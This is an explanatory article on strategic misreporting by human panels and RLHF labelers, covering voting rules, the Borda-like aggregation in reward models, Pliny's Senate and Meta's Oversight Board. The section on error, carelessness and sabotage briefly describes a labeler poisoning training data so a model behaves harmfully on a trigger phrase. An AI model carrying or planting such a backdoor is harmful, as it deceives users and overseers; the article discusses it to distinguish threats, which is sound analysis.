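# Strategic misreporting by human evaluators and oversight panels that must choose one option

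## How many evaluations become one decision

Strategic misreporting means giving an evaluation that differs from one's own view to get a result one prefers. It can happen wherever several people's judgments are combined into one decision, such as those of voters, skating judges or members of a hiring committee. Economists and political theorists study it within social choice theory. The encyclopedia entry *Voting Methods* describes the field's central question as how to combine individual opinions so that the choice reflects the will of the group. Developers of AI systems now face the same question because they shape a model's behavior with the judgments of many people who often disagree.

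In the first case, a company or regulator gives a fixed panel a short list of options, each member submits a report, and a rule agreed in advance uses the reports to select one option. Deciding whether to release a new AI system is one example. Panel members can often guess which options their colleagues favor, and the same result applies to all of them.

Labelers, who compare or score AI responses so that a developer can train a model on the answers, work under different conditions. They may never meet, two of them may never see the same response, and nobody declares a winner, but all their answers still go into one model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so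 on roughly a quarter of the comparisons a second labeler would have disagreed with the first. An evaluator, in either setting, is anyone whose judgment contributes to the joint decision.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant way of tuning language models on human judgments. A language model that has already learned to continue text writes several responses to one prompt, and labelers mark which response they prefer. From many comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, another learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number predicting how much people like that response. For InstructGPT, the fit minimized the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected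 one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. Minimizing this raises the preferred response's reward relative to the rejected one's until the gap between two rewards matches the odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses with a high predicted reward. The developer can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons, but between rounds the reward model replaces the labelers, which saves much human work.

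A panel has an explicit counting rule, but RLHF may not. Coyne lists aggregation as a separate step, in which the developer combines the answers of several labelers who judged the same output, for example by taking the majority answer or recording the percentage on each side. Often there is only one answer per item, and the model is fitted directly to answers from different people. The fitting then aggregates those answers in a way that *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes as opaque or flawed. This implicit aggregation resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often people prefer them to the others.

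### Four kinds of report

The simplest report is a single pick, in which the evaluator names one option and gives no information about the rest. An evaluator who finds the top two options nearly equal therefore submits the same report as one who has the same favorite but thinks the second option would be a disaster. Under the plurality rule, the option with the most picks wins. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), early feedback collection often had labelers select only the best output.

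A ranking puts all the options in order. The simplest way to count rankings gives points for position, so that with three options a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Other methods are just as natural and can give very different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three methods each elect a different option from the same rankings. The first method uses position points. The second drops the option with the fewest first places and then compares the two that remain. The third compares the options in pairs and discards the narrowest majority. Arguments about which method is right go back to the 18th century, when, as *Voting Methods* recounts, Borda and Condorcet disagreed about which candidate ought to win from the same rankings.

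In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two options and says which is better. The simplest way to count these judgments is a majority vote on each pair. A ranking of $K$ options gives a comparison for every pair, $K(K-1)/2$ in all. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between 4 and 9 responses at once, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, and trained the reward model on the pairs. Pairwise majorities do not always produce a winner. In the 23-voter example, the first option beats the second by 12 to 11, the second beats the third by 13 to 10, and the third beats the first by 15 to 8.

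The last kind is the graded score, in which an evaluator rates each option separately, say from 0 to 10. The simplest count adds or averages the scores. Unlike the other three formats, scores show how much better one option is than another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can matter. Suppose a steady kind of response is always worth 1 to an evaluator, while an erratic kind is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. Comparisons will favor the steady kind, which wins 60% of the time, although the erratic kind is worth 4 on average.

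Casper and colleagues note that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing, that people often do not know how to put a number on quality, and that evaluators are less consistent with one another when they score. RLHF uses comparisons largely for these reasons. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the pairwise format as a remedy for inconsistent reward values. The InstructGPT labelers did grade responses from 1 to 7, but those grades served to evaluate the finished models, and the rankings trained the reward model.

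### A panel of nine

A small example shows the differences. Nine people must decide whether to release a new AI system (A), release it with limits (B) or withhold it (C). Their true opinions, as grades out of 10, fall into three groups.

| Members | A: release | B: release with limits | C: withhold | True order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 10 | 6 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Three | 0 | 10 | 5 | B, C, A |
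| Two | 0 | 4 | 10 | C, B, A |

If all nine members report honestly and each picks one option, A gets 4 votes, B gets 3 and C gets 2, so under the plurality rule the panel releases the system without limits. When the same members vote on the options two at a time, B beats A by 5 to 4, because the three who like B best and the two who want the system withheld all prefer limits to an open release. B also beats C by 7 to 2, and even C beats A by 5 to 4.

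So the plurality winner is the option that five of the nine members consider the worst of the three. Everyone reported honestly, but the single picks didn't show that a majority ranked A last or that A's four supporters found B acceptable. One may still doubt that B should win, since a pairwise majority is only one standard among several. But the five members who dislike A have an obvious grievance, and some of them have a way to act on it.

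### Sincere, strategic, pivotal, strategyproof

A sincere report matches what the evaluator thinks of the options. That means naming one's favorite on a single-pick ballot, giving one's real order in a ranking, or giving one's real grades on a score sheet. A strategic misreport departs from the evaluator's view to get a result the evaluator prefers. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined strategic voting in nearly these terms. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a neutral technical term for the same thing. The term should stay neutral because a panel member who misreports may be selfish, or may sincerely believe that the panel is about to do something dangerous.

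A misreport achieves something only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes which option wins. In the plurality vote, each of A's four supporters is pivotal, because B would have won 4 to 3 if any one of them had picked B. If one of the two members who favor C switched to B, A and B would tie at 4, but if both switched, B would win. Switching like this is called a compromise vote. It is less clear when a labeler is pivotal, because a single comparison hardly ever decides anything alone, but one labeler may supply many comparisons that together shift the reward model.

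A rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, emphasized that the rule itself must make such a gain logically impossible, however evaluators actually behave. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof because a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. Gibbard proved in an earlier paper that, with three or more options, every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting.

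Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, carry the definition over to labelers. Let $J_i$ be the value that labeler $i$ places on the trained model, $D_i^*$ the comparisons this labeler would give honestly, $\tilde{D}_i$ the comparisons the labeler would give while pretending to have other preferences, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's data. A training method $\hat{\pi}$ is strategyproof if

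$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat{\pi}(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i}))\right]$$

for every labeler, every pretense and every set of data from the others. They also define a looser version, which tolerates a gain from misreporting of at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. The expectations are there because honest labelers in this model are noisy. They choose the better response more often than the worse one, with a probability that grows with the difference in value, and now and then they choose the worse one. A strange answer is therefore no proof of a misreport. The misreport lies in answering throughout as if one had different preferences.

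### Error, carelessness and sabotage

Bad evaluations have causes other than strategic misreporting, and the remedies differ. An evaluator can report sincerely but be mistaken. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Better tools or better-qualified evaluators might help with that, but a new voting rule would do little to help any one person spot errors.

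Carelessness is different again, because a careless evaluator has hardly formed a view. Developers often pay labelers by the example, and Casper and colleagues point out that this rewards cutting corners. That incentive concerns effort and pay, and the careless labeler has no preference about how the model turns out.

Sabotage is hard to distinguish from strategic misreporting because a saboteur also misreports on purpose. Casper and colleagues describe a labeler who plants a hidden flaw in a model by preferring harmful behavior whenever a trigger phrase appears. Kleine Buening and colleagues separate the two problems by what the analyst assumes. Researchers studying adversarial corruption assume that an attacker has tampered with some fraction of the data and look for ways to learn well regardless, while those studying strategic behavior assume that each labeler is pursuing preferences about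 the final model. A strategic evaluator will tell the truth when honesty serves their preferences, so changing the rule can change their behavior, but it probably won't change the behavior of someone who wants the system to fail.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Any of these, or plain disagreement, could produce the same odd label, so it is hard for an observer to tell which one caused it.

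The word "sincere" assumes that evaluators were asked for their own views, and labelers may not have been. Coyne distinguishes three roles a labeler might have: extending the designers' judgments to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact or about community opinion, and deciding with some authority on behalf of the public. The InstructGPT team wanted the first and, by Coyne's account, used agreement with the researchers as a soft test for selecting labelers. A labeler in that role who answers from personal conviction reports a real opinion but fails at the task. Instructions often leave the role unclear. The definition of a strategic misreport fits best where the organizer wants evaluators' own preferences, as on the nine-member panel.

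### Where the views part

Nearly everyone who studies the subject accepts that evaluators sometimes have a reason to misreport, but they disagree about remedies, starting with the ballot format. A richer ballot gives evaluators more to misstate, even though the panel's plurality result makes it look like the natural fix. Some theorists conclude that no format removes the incentive. Others would add up graded scores, some would take the median grade, and still others would change the incentives directly with payments, adjustable weights or lotteries. Even in standard RLHF, whether labelers can gain by misreporting depends on how they behave. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that the method approaches a strategyproof rule as labelers become fully consistent in choosing the response they prefer, while Kleine Buening and colleagues show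 that noisy choice leaves room for manipulation.

A theorem can show that an evaluator could gain by misreporting, but finding out how often evaluators do so takes empirical evidence. A labeler may not know how the developer will combine the answers, may not care, or may prefer to be honest.

Preventing misreports can also reduce social welfare, the average worth of the result to the people concerned. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best attainable social welfare in the worst case. Whether that loss is worth accepting, or whether a method with a smaller loss could give most of the protection, depends on how much damage misreports do when nobody prevents them.

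## Voting for a second choice to stop the worst option

If all nine panel members vote for their true favorite, option A (release) wins, which is the result that the two members who favor C (withhold) like least. If those two vote for B (release with limits) instead, B wins by 5 to 4, and they get a result they grade at 4 out of 10 instead of 0.

If only one of them switches, A and B tie. A coin toss then gives B an even chance, which is worth 2 on average to the member who switched and is better than a certain win for A. With a coin toss, each of the two therefore gains by switching, whatever the other does. If ties go to A instead, perhaps because the chair favors release, A wins unless both switch. One switch guarantees a win for B only if ties go to B.

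This reasoning is easy because the two members know how the other seven will vote. An evaluator who doesn't know has to weigh several possibilities.

### When the switch pays

Suppose a member ranks C over B over A, and the three results are worth $u_C$, $u_B$ and $u_A$ to that member. One vote matters only when the top two options are so close that it decides between them. Let $p_{AB}$ be the chance that one vote decides between A and B, and define $p_{AC}$ and $p_{BC}$ the same way.

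It helps to compare each ballot with a blank one. A vote for C may lift C over A or over B, and the member likes both changes, so its expected gain is

$$p_{AC}(u_C-u_A)+p_{BC}(u_C-u_B).$$

A vote for B may lift B over A, which the member also likes, but it may lift B over C, which the member doesn't. Its expected gain is

$$p_{AB}(u_B-u_A)-p_{BC}(u_C-u_B).$$

The compromise vote is the better one when the gain from voting for B exceeds the gain from voting for C. Rearranged, that gives

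$$p_{AB}(u_B-u_A)\;>\;p_{AC}(u_C-u_A)+2\,p_{BC}(u_C-u_B).$$

The left side is what the member stands to gain by keeping A out, and the right side is what the member stands to lose by abandoning C. The factor of 2 appears because moving a vote from C to B takes one vote from C and adds one to B, which changes the margin between them by two.

Suppose the member shares the panel's grades of 10 for C, 4 for B and 0 for A, and thinks that one vote has a 0.10 chance of deciding between A and B, a 0.02 chance of deciding between A and C, and a 0.01 chance of deciding between B and C. The left side is $0.10 \times 4 = 0.40$. The right side is $0.02 \times 10 + 2 \times 0.01 \times 6 = 0.32$. The left side is slightly larger, so the member should vote for B. If the chance of deciding between A and C were 0.03, the right side would rise to 0.42 and the member should stay with C.

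The grades matter as much as the chances. With the original chances, the member should switch only if B is worth more than about 3.3. Two people who both rank C over B over A, and who agree completely about the state of the race, can therefore have good reason to vote differently if one gives B a 4 and the other gives it a 3. (Neither should ever vote for A, since a vote for A can only push the result toward something they like less.)

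Multiplying all three chances by the same number does not change whether the inequality holds. The better ballot depends on how likely each close race is relative to the others, so the same condition can apply to a committee and to a national election. The formula is a little rough for a committee because it leaves out three-way ties and treats a vote for X as exactly as likely to decide a race between X and Y as a vote for Y would be. With nine members and a good idea of their views, it is better to list the possible counts directly, as with the coin toss above.

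### Beliefs that make themselves true

To apply the condition, a member needs to judge which two options are most likely to be nearly tied for first, not just which option leads. Someone who is certain that A will win easily thinks all three chances of a near tie are close to zero, so their vote hardly matters. Someone who expects a tight race between A and C should stay with C, however acceptable they find B.

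These chances depend on how other people vote, and those people are making the same kind of guess. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) define a voting equilibrium as an outcome in which voters act on their preferences and their beliefs about which pairs of candidates are in contention, and the result confirms those beliefs. They proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists. The set of equilibria can differ a lot between voting systems, and they compared plurality rule with the Borda count and with approval voting, in which a voter may back as many candidates as they like.

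The nine-member panel has more than one equilibrium under the plurality rule. In one, everyone expects A and B to be the contenders, so the two members who favor C vote for B, and the count is B 5, A 4, C 0. This is an equilibrium because the result matches the expectation and no member can get a better outcome by changing only their own vote.

Suppose a rumor spreads that B's support has collapsed, so everyone expects A and C to be the contenders. The three members who like B best grade B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. They expect close races with the same chances as before, but with B and C exchanged: 0.10 for A and C, 0.02 for A and B, and 0.01 for B and C. Switching to C brings them a gain of $0.10 \times 5 = 0.50$ and a loss of $0.02 \times 10 + 2 \times 0.01 \times 5 = 0.30$, so they should switch. C then gets 5 votes, A gets 4 and B gets none.

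The rumor was false when it started, since B had three firm supporters and could have beaten either rival in a head-to-head vote. It looked true after the count because B got no votes. An observer who saw only the ballots could not tell that seven of the nine members preferred B to the winner.

A third possibility is that both groups switch to their second choice. If the three who favor B vote for C and the two who favor C vote for B, the count is A 4, C 3, B 2, and A still wins even though all five wanted to stop it.

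Voting theorists call this situation a divided majority. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) traces the problem back to Borda in 1781 and summarizes later results showing that a united minority's candidate can win in equilibrium against a divided majority. These results also show that, because there are several equilibria, the election is vulnerable to coordination failures and to influence from anyone who can make one option look like the natural rallying point. On the panel, a chair could do this by remarking before the vote that B is "the realistic alternative". The remark could work without changing anyone's opinion of B, as long as it changed what members expect of one another.

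Models of strategic voting disagree about how completely voters desert an option that seems unlikely to win. Palfrey claimed in 1989, in a passage quoted in *A New Theory of Strategic Voting* (2000), that if voters are rational and their expectations are fulfilled, only two candidates should get any votes. Models by Cox and by Myerson and Weber also have equilibria in which the weaker challenger loses all support. Myatt (2007) objects that trailing challengers in real elections usually keep some votes. In Myatt's model voters coordinate only partially, and how far they do so depends on how popular the candidates really are, how strongly voters care and how precise their information is. This seems more believable for a large electorate. A panel whose members have just told each other their views is closer to the older models, because everyone has heard the same thing.

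Talking also makes the equilibrium in which C wins rather fragile. A's four supporters grade B at 6 and C at 0, so they would rather see B win than C. If all four vote for B and just one of B's three original supporters returns to it, B wins by 5 to 4. These five people would have to agree on the plan, and none of them would gain by breaking the agreement. Colleagues in a meeting could arrange this in a few minutes if somebody noticed the option, but voters who know one another only through opinion polls could hardly do so.

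### Pliny's Senate

One of the earliest known compromise votes took place in Rome in about 105 CE. The consul Afranius Dexter had died violently, and nobody knew whether his household had murdered him or killed him on his own orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny the Younger, a senator, described the debate in a letter (translated in Roman Letters) to the jurist Aristo. Pliny proposed releasing the freedmen after questioning, others proposed banishing them to an island, and a third group wanted them executed.

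Senators voted by moving to one side of the chamber, and the supporters of banishment and death had sat down together. Pliny demanded a separate count for each of the three proposals. He argued that two parties who agreed only in rejecting the third proposal should not combine to outvote it and settle their own quarrel afterward. He asked Aristo to imagine three judges, one for death, one for banishment and one for acquittal, and to consider whether anyone would add the first two together. He also went through the formula for a division phrase by phrase, arguing that it required senators who disagreed to stand apart.

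After Pliny won the argument about procedure, the senator who had proposed death withdrew his motion and supported banishment, and his followers did the same. Pliny guessed that the senator was afraid acquittal would win a three-way count.

The letter contains no figures, and it is vague enough about the result that at least one historian has complained about it. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, thinks it clear that banishment won, and illustrates how with an invented split of 45% for acquittal, 25% for banishment and 30% for death. Honest votes in a three-way count would then acquit the freedmen. Once the 30% move across, banishment wins by 55 to 45. (One sentence in the English translation has acquittal with more support than the other two proposals put together. In that case the move could not have changed anything, and both Whitton and McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public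 Choice*, take the acquitters to be the largest party but short of a majority. That fits the rest of the story much better.)

The senators who wanted death were in the same position as the two panel members who favor C. They could coordinate their votes because everyone could see their leader cross the floor.

McLean calls Pliny the first known theorist of social choice, and credits the voting theorist Robin Farquharson with making Pliny's letter known in the field. Farquharson used the letter as the running example in his *Theory of Voting* (1969), where he compared what shrewd voters would do in a three-way count and in a series of two-way votes. His method, which he called sophisticated voting, first eliminates any way of voting that never gives a voter a better result than a particular alternative and sometimes gives a worse one. Once everyone knows that nobody will vote in those ways,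 other ways of voting may fail the same test, so the method eliminates those too and repeats the process.

The method takes only a few steps with Whitton's figures. Nobody votes for the proposal they like least. The supporters of banishment plausibly preferred acquittal to death, since Pliny pointed out that acquittal and banishment both leave a man his life. If so, only the 30% who want death will ever vote for it. The remaining 70% divide between acquittal and banishment, so one of these must get at least 35% and death cannot win. The supporters of death therefore vote for whichever of the other two proposals they prefer. In the earlier formula, both chances on the right side are zero, so any chance of a close race between acquittal and banishment justifies the switch.

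The same method leaves the nine-member panel with several sensible outcomes, whereas the Senate had only one. After votes for each member's worst option are struck out, C still has up to five possible supporters, because the three who like B best would accept C to stop A. Since C can still win, a vote for C isn't wasted, and nothing more can be struck out. The difference between the two cases comes from the second choices of the people in the middle.

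### Votes taken in sequence

Pliny's opponents wanted a different procedure. As he described it, the supporters of death and banishment would first vote together against acquittal and then vote against each other. He compared this to gladiator contests in which one fighter sits out the early round and then meets the winner, and he complained that proposals no longer have equal chances after the first vote.

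Voters can work out their best vote in such a series by starting from the end. The last vote is between two options, so nobody has a reason to misreport in it, and voters can predict the winner. They can then see which outcomes the previous vote will decide between. In the Senate, a final vote between banishment and death would go to banishment by 70 to 30, since those who favored acquittal would vote for the milder penalty. Everyone who saw this would treat the first vote as a choice between acquittal and banishment, whatever its official wording, and banishment would win it by 55 to 45. The result is the same as in the three-way count after the leader of the death party had moved. McLean says that Pliny's maneuver and his opponent's reply canceled out, and that, on a reasonable assumption about the senators' preferences, banishment would have beaten each of the other options in a straight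 vote.

In that case the senators did not need to vote strategically, because in each vote they could join the side that contained their favorite. The order of questions can change this. Suppose the nine-member panel first votes yes or no on one option and, if it rejects that option, chooses between the other two.

| Question put first | If the panel rejects it | Result if members back the side with their favorite | Result if members look ahead |
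|---|---|---|---|
| A: release? | B beats C, 7 to 2 | B | B |
| B: release with limits? | C beats A, 5 to 4 | C | B |
| C: withhold? | B beats A, 5 to 4 | B | B |

The problem arises when the panel votes on B first. A's four supporters want an open release, so they are tempted to vote no to keep A under consideration. If they do, and the two members who favor C also vote no, B fails by 6 to 3. The panel then chooses between A and C, and C wins by 5 to 4, so A's supporters have helped bring about the result they consider worst by voting against B.

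If A's supporters work backward, they see that rejecting B leads to C, not A. They then vote yes, although B is only their second choice, and B passes by 7 to 2. Here the largest group on the panel has to compromise, whereas under the plurality rule the smallest group did.

If its members look ahead, the order of voting doesn't change this panel's choice, because B beats each of its rivals head to head. But in the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, every option loses to one of the others. If those voters look ahead, the option put to the vote first always wins, because it beats the option that would win if they rejected it. The chair can therefore decide the outcome by choosing which option goes first.

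Looking ahead also requires a good deal of knowledge. A's supporters have to know that C would beat A by one vote in the final vote. If they think one of the five would switch to A, voting no might be worth the risk. Vasić (2023), in *Did Pliny the Younger Attempt to Rig the Vote*, faults Pliny on related grounds, because he asked for a three-way vote after he could see who was sitting where. Vasić argues that a three-way vote can be legitimate, but only if the members agree on it beforehand.

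### What changes in a small panel

Much of the theory of strategic voting concerns national elections, where one vote almost never decides the result. If a million other voters each toss a coin between two options, the chance that they split evenly, leaving one more vote to decide, is about 0.08%. With eight other voters it is 27%, and with four it is 37.5%. Real voters don't choose at random, and the chances will be lower on a lopsided panel, but one vote is still much more likely to decide the result on a small panel than in a national election.

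Multiplying all three of a member's chances of being pivotal by the same factor changes how much the member gains from the better ballot, but not which ballot is better. In the example with 0.40 against 0.32, switching gained the member 0.08 on a ten-point scale. If the chances were a thousand times smaller, the gain would be 0.00008, and even a faint dislike of voting insincerely would outweigh it. The panel member who knows the count and faces a coin toss gains 2 points by switching. Panel members therefore probably have a stronger incentive to misreport than voters in large electorates, though how often people act on it is an empirical question.

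Through discussion before the vote, members can learn roughly how many support each option instead of guessing. Once they know that four favor A, three favor B and two favor C, the two who favor C can see that they can stop A by voting for B. But if everyone knows that the discussion will guide the vote, members have reasons to distort what they say in it. The three who favor B could announce that they will never vote for C, so that the other two have to vote for B to stop A. Those two could make the same announcement about B, and if both groups follow through, A wins.

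A's supporters have an incentive to praise the other two for sticking to their principles. Discussion also lets members change the options by bargaining. The two who favor C might offer to support B in return for stricter limits, and the panel would then vote on an option that was not on the original list.

Whether colleagues can see each vote also matters. In the Senate, followers could copy their leader because they saw him walk across the room. Named votes let members check whether others have kept a promise, which makes it safer to switch together. But members who switch must do so publicly, and one who has argued for an hour that the system is too dangerous to release will have to explain a vote to release it with limits. A secret ballot avoids this embarrassment, but members can't check each other's votes, so someone who promises to vote for B can still vote for C.

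A panel usually meets more than once, so its members can trade votes across cases. Someone may accept a second choice today because a colleague did the same last month. Members also acquire reputations. If a member is known to give way whenever the alternative looks bad enough, others will hold out, expecting them to do so. That member may decide to lose a vote or two to be taken seriously later. This makes single votes hard to interpret, since a member who refuses a compromise that would clearly get them a better result now may be trying to strengthen their position in later votes.

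The size of the required majority matters as well. The cardinals who elect the pope are a small panel that must choose one person, and McLean recounts that the Church settled on a two-thirds rule in 1179. The rule brought stability but also long deadlocks. During the election of 1241 to 1243 the head of Rome's civil administration locked the cardinals in an old and unhygienic building under police guard. If the nine-member panel needed six votes, the five opponents of A could no longer settle the matter by uniting behind B. They would need at least one of A's supporters, who could hold out for looser limits. Everyone then has some reason to vote for a second choice eventually, and the outcome depends a good deal on who finds delay most painful. (All this assumes that members want different things. Jurors who share a goal can have reasons to misreport too, but these come from what each infers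 from the others' votes.)

### The rules of Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to remove posts or leave them up. Under the Board's bylaws (2025), a standard case goes to a panel of five members. Members are assigned at random, subject to availability, but at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. The panel deliberates in private, every panelist must vote, and the Board does not publish the panelists' names. Under the Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), panels aim for consensus but may decide by majority.

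Under these rules, panelists have no reason to cast a compromise vote on the main question. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board can uphold or overturn Meta's decision. With five votes and no abstentions, a tie is impossible. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, so a panelist who finds both outcomes unsatisfactory still does best by voting honestly for the less bad one.

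However, the panel also writes a rationale for its yes-or-no decision and may add recommendations to Meta, and many versions of each are possible. One panelist drafts the text, and the rulebook requires all panelists to approve it before it moves forward. Any panelist, including one who lost the vote, can therefore hold up a draft over its wording. This again gives panelists an incentive to settle for a second choice, or to pretend that their second choice is unacceptable.

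After the panel has finished, the whole Board reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The first panel can therefore choose its ruling by working backward from the Board's likely response. Suppose the panel's majority values a broad ruling at 10 and a narrow one at 6, and expects a new panel's ruling to be worth 3 to them on average. If the narrow ruling is sure to pass, they should choose it whenever they think the broad one has more than a 57% chance of being sent back. They may write the narrow ruling without anyone misreporting their preferences in a vote. In expedited cases, which the Board must finish within 30 days, and in summary decisions, the panel's vote is final, so it doesn't have this reason for caution.

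When a panel of Meta's Oversight Board can't agree, its decision includes the dissenting views, so a member who reports honestly and loses still gets their view published. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* describes a case in which a majority upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos about transgender people. The published decision attributed some passages to the majority and others to the minority, without naming the members of either group. Anonymity protects panelists from outside pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a member has changed sides.

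Colleagues can tell, and they may work together for years, since members serve three-year terms for up to nine years. Random assignment to panels makes it hard to promise a colleague a favor in the next case, because the two may not sit on the next panel together. But both will take part in the full Board's review, so some trading is still possible.

Choosing cases is one of two other tasks that give members more than two options. A committee uses a shortlist to choose the cases the Board will hear, by consensus if possible and otherwise by simple majority. If the committee can choose only a few, a member whose preferred case has little support may do better to back a second choice to keep out a third.

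Meta can also ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, which is general advice on its rules. A panel approves a text by majority, and the full Board then votes on it. If the Board rejects the text, the co-chairs either return it to the panel or appoint a new panel. A Board member who thinks the text is mediocre has to compare it with what a second attempt would produce, and may well vote for the text. As in the panel's vote on B, a yes vote may mean only that the member expects a rejection to lead to something worse.

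## How reward learning counts labelers' comparisons

Unlike a panel member, who casts a final vote, a labeler can change the trained model only by changing how the reward model ranks responses. The incentive to misreport therefore depends on how the fitting procedure turns comparisons into a ranking.

### One reward for people who disagree

The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two rewards into the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$:

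$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 in favor of $a$ means the person picks $a$ about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The InstructGPT team used this formula to fit its reward model.

The formula describes one person with one set of values who sometimes picks the worse response, but developers apply it to answers from many people with different values. Suppose three of five labelers always prefer X to Y, and the other two always prefer Y. X wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fit gives X a reward about 0.41 higher than Y's. The result would be the same if all five leaned slightly toward X and each picked it 60% of the time. The reward model doesn't receive the labeler's identity, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

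Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. Those students have a strong reason to want more influence, but the comparisons don't let them express how much the grant matters to them.

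### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. A response's average win rate is the share of labelers' answers that prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. This average is the Borda count on a different scale. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any reward.

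The proof starts from the point where the fit has reached its minimum, so that nudging any one reward up or down no longer helps. For response $a$, this means that

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is now the share of the labelers' answers that prefer $a$ to $c$. The left side is the total number of wins the model predicts for $a$, counting one contest against each rival, and the right side is the total in the data. The model can be wrong about individual pairs, but it has to get each response's total right.

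Now suppose that $a$ has a higher total than $b$ in the data, but that the fit gave $a$ a reward no higher than $b$'s. The model would then predict that $a$ does no better than $b$ against any third response, and that $a$ has at most an even chance against $b$ itself. So $a$'s predicted total could not be higher than $b$'s. But the predicted totals equal the actual ones, and $a$'s actual total is higher. This is a contradiction, so $a$ must have the higher reward. (Developers often add a penalty that keeps rewards from growing too large. The equation then has an extra term, but the argument still works.)

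Even when everyone is honest, the Borda order can differ from both majority opinion and average worth, so a surprising order of rewards is not evidence that anyone misreported. In an example from the same paper, 60% of people value P at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value Q at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values R at 2. P has the highest average worth, and 60% of people prefer it to each of its rivals. But Q gets the highest reward, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with P and 90% of its comparisons with R, which averages to 65%, compared with 60% for P.

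If the nine panel members compared the options honestly, B (release with limits) would have an average win rate of 0.67, A (release) 0.44 and C (withhold) 0.39. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would rank B first, whereas the plurality rule chose A.

### Burying a rival response

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from this that labelers may have the same incentive. They did not test this inference on people. Their experiments concern how to detect hidden context, for example in data that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. An and Du repeat the Borda result in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). The mathematics establishes the incentive but not how many labelers act on it.

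In a simple example, five labelers compare three responses. Three labelers rank them X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, X, Z, so everyone agrees that Z is the worst. The two who prefer Y then answer as if their order were Y, Z, X.

| Response | Average win rate, honest answers | Average win rate after burying |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0 | 0.2 |

Y now leads, although three of the five labelers prefer X to Y and said so. Y's win rate has not changed. The other two labelers put Y ahead by lowering X's win rate, and they had to answer falsely only when comparing X with Z. They answered truthfully when comparing X with Y and Y with Z.

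Labelers can gain by lying about X and Z here because the fit places all three responses on one scale, so their answers about X and Z also affect the order of X and Y. If the comparison of X with Z were a separate vote, nobody would gain by lying in it. With no penalty on large rewards, the fitted model predicts that people prefer Y to X about 58% of the time, although labelers chose Y in 40% of their answers comparing the two.

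The result also depends on how often the developer has labelers compare each pair. If they compare every pair equally often, the false answers put Y ahead. If they compared X with Y twice as often as each other pair, the same false answers would produce a tie, and if they compared X with Y more often than that, X would stay ahead.

A different rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats by a majority, would have kept X first despite this lie, because X still beats both Y and Z by three to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer could apply such a rule using the same comparisons. Other lies might succeed against it.

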